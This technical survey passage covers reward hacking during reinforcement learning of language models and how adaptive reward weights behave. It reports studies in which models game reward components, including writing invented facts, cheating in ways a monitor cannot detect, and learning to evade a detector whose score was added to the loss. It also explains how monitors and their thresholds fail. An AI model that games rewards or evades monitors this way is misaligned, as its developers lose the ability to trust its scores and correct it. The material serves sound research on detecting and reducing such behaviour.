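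| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 1.40 |
| Double weight on detail | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 1.46 |
| Double weight, standard judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 1.35 |
| Double weight, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 1.27 |
| Double weight, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 1.36 |

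The model with a double weight on detail has the highest total in the table, even though its paragraphs were full of invented facts. A developer watching only the total would have preferred it to the model that wrote far more accurate biographies, but the separate scores make the problem obvious.

The improved monitors had lower alarm thresholds, and their runs used easier training examples. The team also chose a more capable judge and switched the probe from penalties to screening. On biographies, the improved judge eliminated hacking, while the improved probe reduced it by only 9 percentage points. On medical questions, both brought hacking down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The judge did so without reducing correct answers, which fell by 1.2 points with the probe.

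Lower thresholds also mean more false alarms. In a test on sample answers, the improved medical probe caught 75% of hacks but flagged 48% of acceptable answers. Screening at that false-alarm rate would discard nearly half of the good training data.

The ICML 2026 abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that better-designed interventions cut hacking from 70–100% to 0%. The fuller November version, however, reports that only some interventions returned hacking to its level before training, and that none fully removed it without affecting performance.

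### When fewer alarms don't mean less hacking

Once a monitor's verdict affects the reward, it becomes another reward component the policy can game. *hacktrace* (2026), a study of detectors for hacking in code, describes this as a feedback loop in which training changes the behaviour the monitor has to detect. The policy can trigger fewer alarms by hacking less or by hacking in ways the monitor misses.

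Suppose a monitor flags 5% of honest answers and 90% of hacks, and its overall alarm rate falls to 7% during training. If it still works as well as before, about 2% of answers are hacks. But if it now catches only 7.5% of hacks, the same alarm rate means that 80% of answers are hacks.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, show how this could mislead a developer. They trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles with a monitor that could detect only one of several ways to cheat. With a penalty for detected cheating, the model stopped cheating in that way but cheated in another on about 26% of attempts. If a developer chose among the conventionally trained models by their reward and detected cheating, they would pick a penalised model that appeared not to cheat but did so on 28% of attempts.

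To check whether the policy has learned to evade the detector used in training, a developer can use a second detector that never affects training. The developer runs it on a sample of rollouts from each checkpoint and compares its alarms with the first detector's. If the first detector's alarm rate falls while the second's stays high, the policy has probably learned to evade the first.

But the second detector may share the first one's weaknesses. Wong and colleagues tested this with three judges that were not used in training. In three runs with Qwen3 235B as the monitor, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the other judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%. The researchers caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have lost less accuracy.

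The second detector also stops being independent if the developer uses it to choose which runs to keep, because picking the cleanest-looking of 20 runs favours those that hack in ways this detector misses. A different kind of check is therefore more valuable than another judge. Hidden tests are the best option for code. For other tasks, the developer can read transcripts or log simple facts about behaviour, such as how many search turns an agent takes per question.

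### GRAFT: learning the hack in a removable part

Ward and colleagues also propose Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT), which uses a monitor without changing the reward. GRAFT confines what the model learns from flagged rollouts to parameters that the developer later deletes.

1. The developer freezes the original model and adds two small sets of neurons to every layer, called *retain* and *forget*.
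2. The model generates rollouts with both sets switched on.
3. Unflagged rollouts update both sets. Flagged rollouts update only the forget set, with twice the usual strength so that the overall pressure stays the same.
4. The retain set also trains by itself on separate tasks, ideally ones without loopholes.
5. After training, the developer deletes the forget set.

A flagged hack keeps its full reward, so hiding it from the monitor doesn't increase the reward. Training may therefore do little to favor hacks that the monitor can't detect.

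On the arithmetic puzzles, the model's cheating rate rose from 4.7% of attempts before training to as much as 38%, then fell to 1.6% after the team deleted the forget set. In a version where cheating was impossible, the final model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model. When the team updated both sets on every rollout and then deleted one, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts, so deletion alone does not explain the drop to 1.6%. Inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT in a variant where only half of the prompts allowed cheating.

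The team also trained a tiny 135-million-parameter model on six toy tasks. Penalties and screening left high rates of undetectable hacking. GRAFT removed most hacking, both detectable and undetectable, but the model often learned the real task less well than one trained with penalties. GRAFT's results also depend on which hacks the monitor can detect. When the team swapped the detectable and undetectable hacks in an addition task, the final model hacked about 60% of the time. In a sorting task that strongly favoured hacking, the model stopped making honest attempts, so it had no good examples to learn from.

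A third experiment used supervised fine-tuning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and the team labelled only a fifth of those. When prompted to hack, the GRAFT-trained model did so on none of 99 test tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data did so on about 30%. Without that prompt, most methods had low hacking rates, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The team trained only one model with each method.

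GRAFT's reinforcement learning results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters, short single-answer tasks, and monitors that follow simple rules. Ward and colleagues also chose tasks where penalties were known to fail, so their results don't show how often GRAFT would be the better choice. They have not tested it in reinforcement learning with a language model as judge. It is also unclear how well the method would work on frontier models. According to Anthropic, reward hacking becomes harder to monitor and reduce as these models advance.

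### A detector built before the hacking began

Most detectors learn from examples of the fault, so the model has to misbehave first. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, instead built a detector on an early checkpoint of a coding model and applied it unchanged to a later one.

The early checkpoint was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, which hacked in five of 1,995 answers. Another language model wrote about 1,000 sample solutions. Some exploited known flaws in the test software, some discussed exploiting them before rejecting the idea, and others solved the problem without mentioning them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fed these solutions through GPT-OSS-20B and trained a small network to recognise hacking from the model's internal activity.

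They then applied the detector to a version of the model that had learned to hack during 360 steps of reinforcement learning. Among 553 answers, it caught all 278 that the researchers' rules labelled as hacks and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 275. Ten of those 14 contained reasoning about an exploit, so some false alarms may have been useful warnings. The detector also located the hacking within an answer, scoring a random hacking token higher than a random ordinary token 99.5% of the time.

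This experiment is strong evidence that a detector can keep working after a training update, but the researchers knew which hacks to expect. The prompt contained descriptions of three exploits and an instruction not to use them. The people who designed the instructions for the sample texts had also read some of the later model's answers, although they didn't give those answers to the model that wrote the texts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an early detector would recognise an unforeseen hack.

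Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used the detector during training. In three runs of 720 steps, they penalised flagged tokens and gave heavily flagged answers no reward for passing tests. Hacking stayed near zero, and the models solved more held-out problems honestly than models trained without a monitor. A simpler probe worked about as well as the detector.

To check whether training had weakened the detector, the researchers ran the same labelled answers through the newly trained models. The detector still flagged nearly all the known hacks. But when they added the detector's score directly to the loss, so that training could adjust the model's parameters to lower that score, by step 720 the original alarm rules no longer flagged known hacks.

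A developer can use the same test on any monitor that reads a model's internal activity. The test doesn't work for a judge that reads only text, because a fixed judge gives an old answer about the same score no matter how much the policy has changed. Testing such a judge requires fresh rollouts with independently checked labels.

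## Reward weights that adjust themselves

In the coding experiments, some penalties were too small to stop hacking, while others were large enough to ruin many runs. Any reward weight can be too small or too large, and developers usually choose it before training, when they know least about how the model will respond. A rule that changes the weight during the run could correct a bad choice. Per-component normalisation changes weights as a side effect, while other methods change them deliberately, most often by comparing a component's score with a target.

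### When a higher score means worse answers

A reward component usually stands in for a quality that is harder to measure. *Overoptimisation* happens when training raises the component so far that the quality itself falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI with a large scoring model in place of human raters. They trained smaller scoring models to imitate its judgements, then trained policies to raise the smaller models' scores. The large model's score, which they call the gold score, rose and then fell. A curve with two coefficients fitted it well:

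gold score = d(α − β · log d), where d = √KL

Here KL is the policy's divergence from its starting point, and d is the square root of KL. The curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at 1.36 when KL is 7.4 and returns to its starting value of zero when KL reaches 55. The smaller model's score can keep rising over this whole range.

In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A KL penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings. Stopping early is a reasonable remedy for a single reward, but with several components, one may pass its peak while another is still far below its own, so no single stopping point suits them all.

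### Holding each component near its peak

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried to limit each reward component separately in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward component, METEOR, measures how closely the line matches the original, counting synonyms as well as exact words. The other is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same intent, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise.

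To represent real quality, the team averaged six other automatic measures of wording and variety. When they trained on either component alone, this average rose and then fell. They call the turning point the component's *proxy point*.

Correlation between components can move these points. Suppose quality is best when component A scores 6 and component B scores 4, and falls with the square of the distance from each. If training on either component alone raises the other by the same amount, quality peaks in both runs when A and B are at 5. A developer who relied on these runs would set the target for A too low and the target for B too high. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to quality as a function of both scores and used its highest point to set the targets. These targets worked better than targets found one component at a time.

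The main experiments used targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. To reach them, the team gave each component a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight that training adjusts until a condition holds. The basic rule is

μ ← μ + η · (target − average score)

where η is the step size. The weight rises while the score is below its target and falls once the score is above it. In the version that aims to hit each target exactly, the weight applied is tanh(μ), which always lies between −1 and 1. A negative weight makes training push the score back down. The main objective is to stay close to the original model, and it gains influence as the other weights fall.

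| Aim for each component | Main objective | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the target or exceed it | Stay close to the original model | Beat fixed weights, but intent kept rising past its target |
| Hit the target exactly | Stay close to the original model | Best quality at the end of training |
| Stay below the target | Maximise both components | Worse than the other two, with unstable weights |

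Each result comes from five runs of 128,000 steps. The team used ten trial runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to find the proxy points, so the comparison was fair in that respect. Lowering both targets by 10% made quality improve faster at first but level off sooner. Raising both by 10% led to overoptimisation, because the scores stayed below their targets and training kept pushing them up.

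The experiment shows that multipliers can hold two scores near chosen values. It is weaker evidence that people would prefer the resulting text, because Moskovitz and colleagues deliberately chose a quality measure that both components would overoptimise. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a reward model based on a language model, but controlled only one component.

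Finding the targets also takes a lot of training, about 1.4 million steps for ten trial runs and a final one. The team cut this to 256,000 with a search that changes the targets during a single run and checks quality each time the model reaches them. Some targets were unreachable, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score, and the search could waste most of the run on them, so the team limited each attempt to an eighth of the total steps.

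### Helpfulness within a harm limit

Sometimes a developer wants as much as possible of one quality and only needs another to stay within a limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this to a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Crowdworkers ranked its answers separately for helpfulness and harm. The team trained one model to score helpfulness and another to give each answer a cost, which is positive if the answer is harmful. The weight λ on the cost follows the rule

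log λ ← log λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

where α sets the speed and the average covers recent batches. The training loss is divided by 1 + λ, so helpfulness has a share of 1/(1 + λ) and harm has the rest.

After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts had dropped from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the answers more helpful. These improvements can't all be attributed to the changing weight, because every round also included new human rankings and newly trained scoring models, and from the second round researchers added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers.

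A more informative comparison used seven fixed weights. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 penalized harm too little, while 5, 10 and 100 penalized it so much that helpfulness suffered. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4, acting as judge, still rated the results below those of *Safe RLHF*. The comparison included no weights between 2 and 5, so a better fixed weight may exist.

Developers still have to choose the cost limit and how fast the weight adjusts. After the first round, Dai and colleagues lowered the limit from 0 to −3 and made the weight adjust four times as fast. Because the limit applies to the average cost, harmless answers can offset very harmful ones. If 98 answers have a cost of −1 and two have a cost of 40, the average is −0.18, which satisfies a limit of 0. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that the method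 gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit.

### Schedules, spreads, gradients and broken rules

More recent methods use other evidence to decide when a weight should change.

| Method | Update rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | w = min(1, t/T) | The step number t, with T chosen in advance |
| Relative spread | wₖ = CVₖ / ΣCV, where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean | How much a component's scores vary within the batch |
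| Gradient overlap | wₖ ← wₖ · exp(τIₖ), then rescale the weights to add up to 1 | Iₖ, the inner product of a component's gradient with the sum of all the gradients |
| Constrained GRPO | Raise zₖ if violations exceed the limit and lower it if they don't, then set wₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(z) | The share of rollouts that break rule k |

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) uses a schedule to train a model that answers questions about images. The model also writes down the relevant facts from the image and answers again from those facts alone. During a warm-up, the formula steadily raises the weight on this second task from 0 to 1 and lowers the weight on answering from the image from 1 to 0, where it stays. A schedule is predictable and easy to repeat, but it shifts the weight even if the model hasn't learned the first task.

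The relative-spread rule comes from He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*. They argue that once a model has mastered a component, the remaining variation in that component's scores is mostly noise, so the weight should move to components that still vary. On a tool-calling benchmark, *SAW* raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1 percentage points across two model sizes and two training methods. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) also moves weight away from mastered rewards.

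For a pass-or-fail check, relative spread rises as the pass rate falls, from 0.1 at a pass rate of 99% to 1 at 50% and 9.9 at 1%. A check that 1% of answers pass would therefore get 91% of the weight when paired with one that half the answers pass. This is useful if the first check measures a skill the model can still learn. If the check is broken and passes 1% of answers at random, most of the weight goes to noise.

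Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed the gradient rule in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. A component gains weight if it has a large gradient and if improving it would also improve the others. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, each starting with a weight of one third. The weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

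With GRPO, this model matched the best fixed-weight model's 83.6% accuracy while using 650 tokens per answer instead of 831. With another training method, RLOO, its answers were also shorter, but it was one point less accurate than the best fixed-weight model. The gains were limited on two other models, for which shorter answers meant lower accuracy.

The rule gives more weight to components that agree, which is risky when a developer adds a component to restrain the others. Suppose the gradients for accuracy, clarity and safety each have length 1. The accuracy and clarity gradients have an inner product of 0.8 with each other, and each has an inner product of −0.4 with the safety gradient. The value of I is then 1.4 each for accuracy and clarity but only 0.2 for safety. If these values stay the same and τ is 0.01, the weight on safety falls from 33% to 13% in 100 steps.

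Lu and colleagues also tested a rule that keeps the developer's relative weights fixed. It multiplies the total reward by between 0.5 and 2, with a larger factor when the latest checkpoint achieves a new best trade-off on validation problems. Standard GRPO would cancel this factor, since multiplying every reward in a group by the same number doesn't change the advantages. The differences they report for GRPO may therefore be due to chance or to details of their implementation.

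### A target the model can't reach

Rules that respond to a shortfall have a weakness in common, which is easiest to see in the simplest version. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes one for GRPO that starts each weight at 0 and updates it as follows:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (target − average score))

Suppose the target is 0.5, the model can't get above 0.4, and the step size η is 0.5. The shortfall of 0.1 adds 0.05 to the weight at every step, so the weight reaches 10 after 200 steps. The developer then fixes the problem, and the score rises to 0.55. The excess of 0.05 removes only 0.025 per step, so the weight takes 400 steps to return to 0. During that time, training keeps rewarding the model for raising a score that is already above its target.

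The total reward is misleading while a weight is adjusting, because it changes even if the model's behaviour doesn't. If the main reward is 0.6 and the component's score is 0.4, the total rises from 0.6 to 4.6 as the weight climbs from 0 to 10. Some formulas subtract the target from the score first. With a target of 0.5, the total then falls from 0.6 to −0.4. Developers can compare totals from different steps only if they recalculate them with the same weights.

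The weight in *Safe RLHF*, λ, can climb even faster because it also appears on the right-hand side of its own update rule. With the third round's settings and an average cost stuck 1 point above the limit, λ would rise from 1 to 11.6 in 24 updates and to 38 in two more. Dividing the loss by 1 + λ keeps the model updates from growing with λ, but at λ = 38 helpfulness would get less than 3% of the weight.

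You can't tell from a shortfall alone why a component is below its target. The model may need more practice, the target may be impossible, or the grader may have failed and be returning zero for every answer. If the grader has failed, the rising weight has no effect at first, because a component that never varies contributes nothing to GRPO's advantages. When the grader starts working again, its scores count ten times as much as the developer might expect.

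A component that the model can game is worse. Raising its weight increases the reward for gaming it, and once the model finds a trick, the score reaches its target and the weight falls. The log looks the same as it would if the rule had worked as intended. Setting a target for the honesty reward in the earlier example could produce this pattern, since blanket caveats would meet the target.

### Oscillation and the weights that actually apply

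Even when the target is reachable, the weight and the policy can both overshoot because each responds to the other with a delay. In one run of Moskovitz and colleagues' "stay below the target" version, the weights and scores swing widely throughout training. The theory behind multipliers guarantees only that their averages settle, and only under simplified conditions. Averaging several runs can hide the swings, so a developer should plot each run separately.

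A component's logged weight may also be a poor measure of its influence on training. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, studied what happens when GRPO adds up the weighted components before normalising them. A component's influence then depends on its standard deviation as well as its weight, so one with a weight of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has less than half the influence of one with a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 2.

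In the paper's experiments with a simple game, where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava, the effective weights of the goal and the lava penalty swapped order during training. In a driving task, the rule for staying on the road had almost the maximum weight, but the model still missed the rule's 99% target. Progress along the route kept improving, even though it was part of an objective whose weight was close to zero. A developer reading the logged weights would have thought that training was almost entirely focused on staying on the road.

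Normalising each component before applying the weights made the model respond much faster. On difficult test scenes, it stayed on the road 92.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% when the components were added before normalising and 78.9% before reinforcement learning. This is still well below the 99% target, so even a rule that adjusts weights properly can fall short.

### Why fixed weights can be worse

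Even when weights are fixed, a reward component loses influence as its scores converge, so the balance between components no longer matches the developer's priorities. Fixed weights that work for one training length can also fail at another. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times as long as planned, quality was less stable with fixed weights than with multipliers that adjusted during training.

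The driving experiment gives stronger evidence for adjusting weights during training. The starting model had an overall score of 0.651 on the difficult real-world scenes. With separately normalised components, training with equal fixed weights reduced the score to 0.490, and weights chosen from the starting model's behaviour gave 0.623. Adjusting the weights during training raised it to 0.774, but progress along the route fell from 0.836 to 0.796.

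Girgis and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, making short answers the main objective and setting a target for correctness. Their model got 88.7% of the problems right, using 257 tokens per answer, while the model trained with GDPO got 76.8% right using 127. Better fixed weights might have narrowed this gap, but finding them would have taken more training runs.

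Targets are often easier to choose than weights. "Leave the road in no more than 1% of drives" has a clear meaning, whereas the effect of a weight of 0.8 depends on the scale and spread of everything else in the reward. A multiplier is also useful to monitor because, if it keeps climbing, the target is hard to reach, conflicts with another objective or depends on a faulty score.

### Limits on automatic changes

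A cap is the simplest safeguard. In the example of the unreachable target, a cap of 2 would stop the weight from rising after 40 steps, and undoing the increase would take 80 steps instead of 400. The cap has to apply to the stored value as well as to the weight used in training. Otherwise the stored value still climbs to 10, and the weight used in training stays at 2 for the first 320 steps after the problem is fixed.

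*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses capped multipliers to keep agents within a budget. If a multiplier settles at a positive value below its cap, the agent overspends exactly as often as the limit allows. That result doesn't hold at the cap, so a multiplier that stays there should trigger an alarm.

Slower updates also limit the damage. In the example, halving the step size means the weight reaches only 5 after 200 steps, although it still takes 400 steps to unwind. Averaging the score over more batches makes the weight less sensitive to noise, but the added delay can make oscillation worse. Momentum carries earlier changes forward, and Moskovitz and colleagues found it helpful to use little or none, because weights otherwise stayed high for too long after the model had met its targets.

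The log should include every weight alongside the raw components and their covariance shares, to expose a swap like the one in the lava game. A second total reward, calculated with the starting weights, can be compared across steps. Held-out evaluation is still necessary to catch a gamed component.

*SAW* keeps the developer's priorities separate from the automatic adjustment by multiplying each automatic weight by a fixed one that the developer chooses. The log preserves the developer's choice, but the product can still drift far from it. Setting an approved range for the product is therefore safer. For example, the rule might be able to halve or double a weight, but any larger change would need a person's approval.

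Before approving a larger change, that person should check that the grader works, read some high-scoring rollouts and confirm that at least a few reach the target legitimately. Pausing for approval takes time, and a large run may produce more requests than people can review carefully. The developer can instead change weights only between runs, as Eureka does when it rewrites a reward, and use a separate measure to reject a bad change before it affects the final model. This is practical for small models, but for a large one the developer may have to test the change on a short branch from a saved checkpoint.
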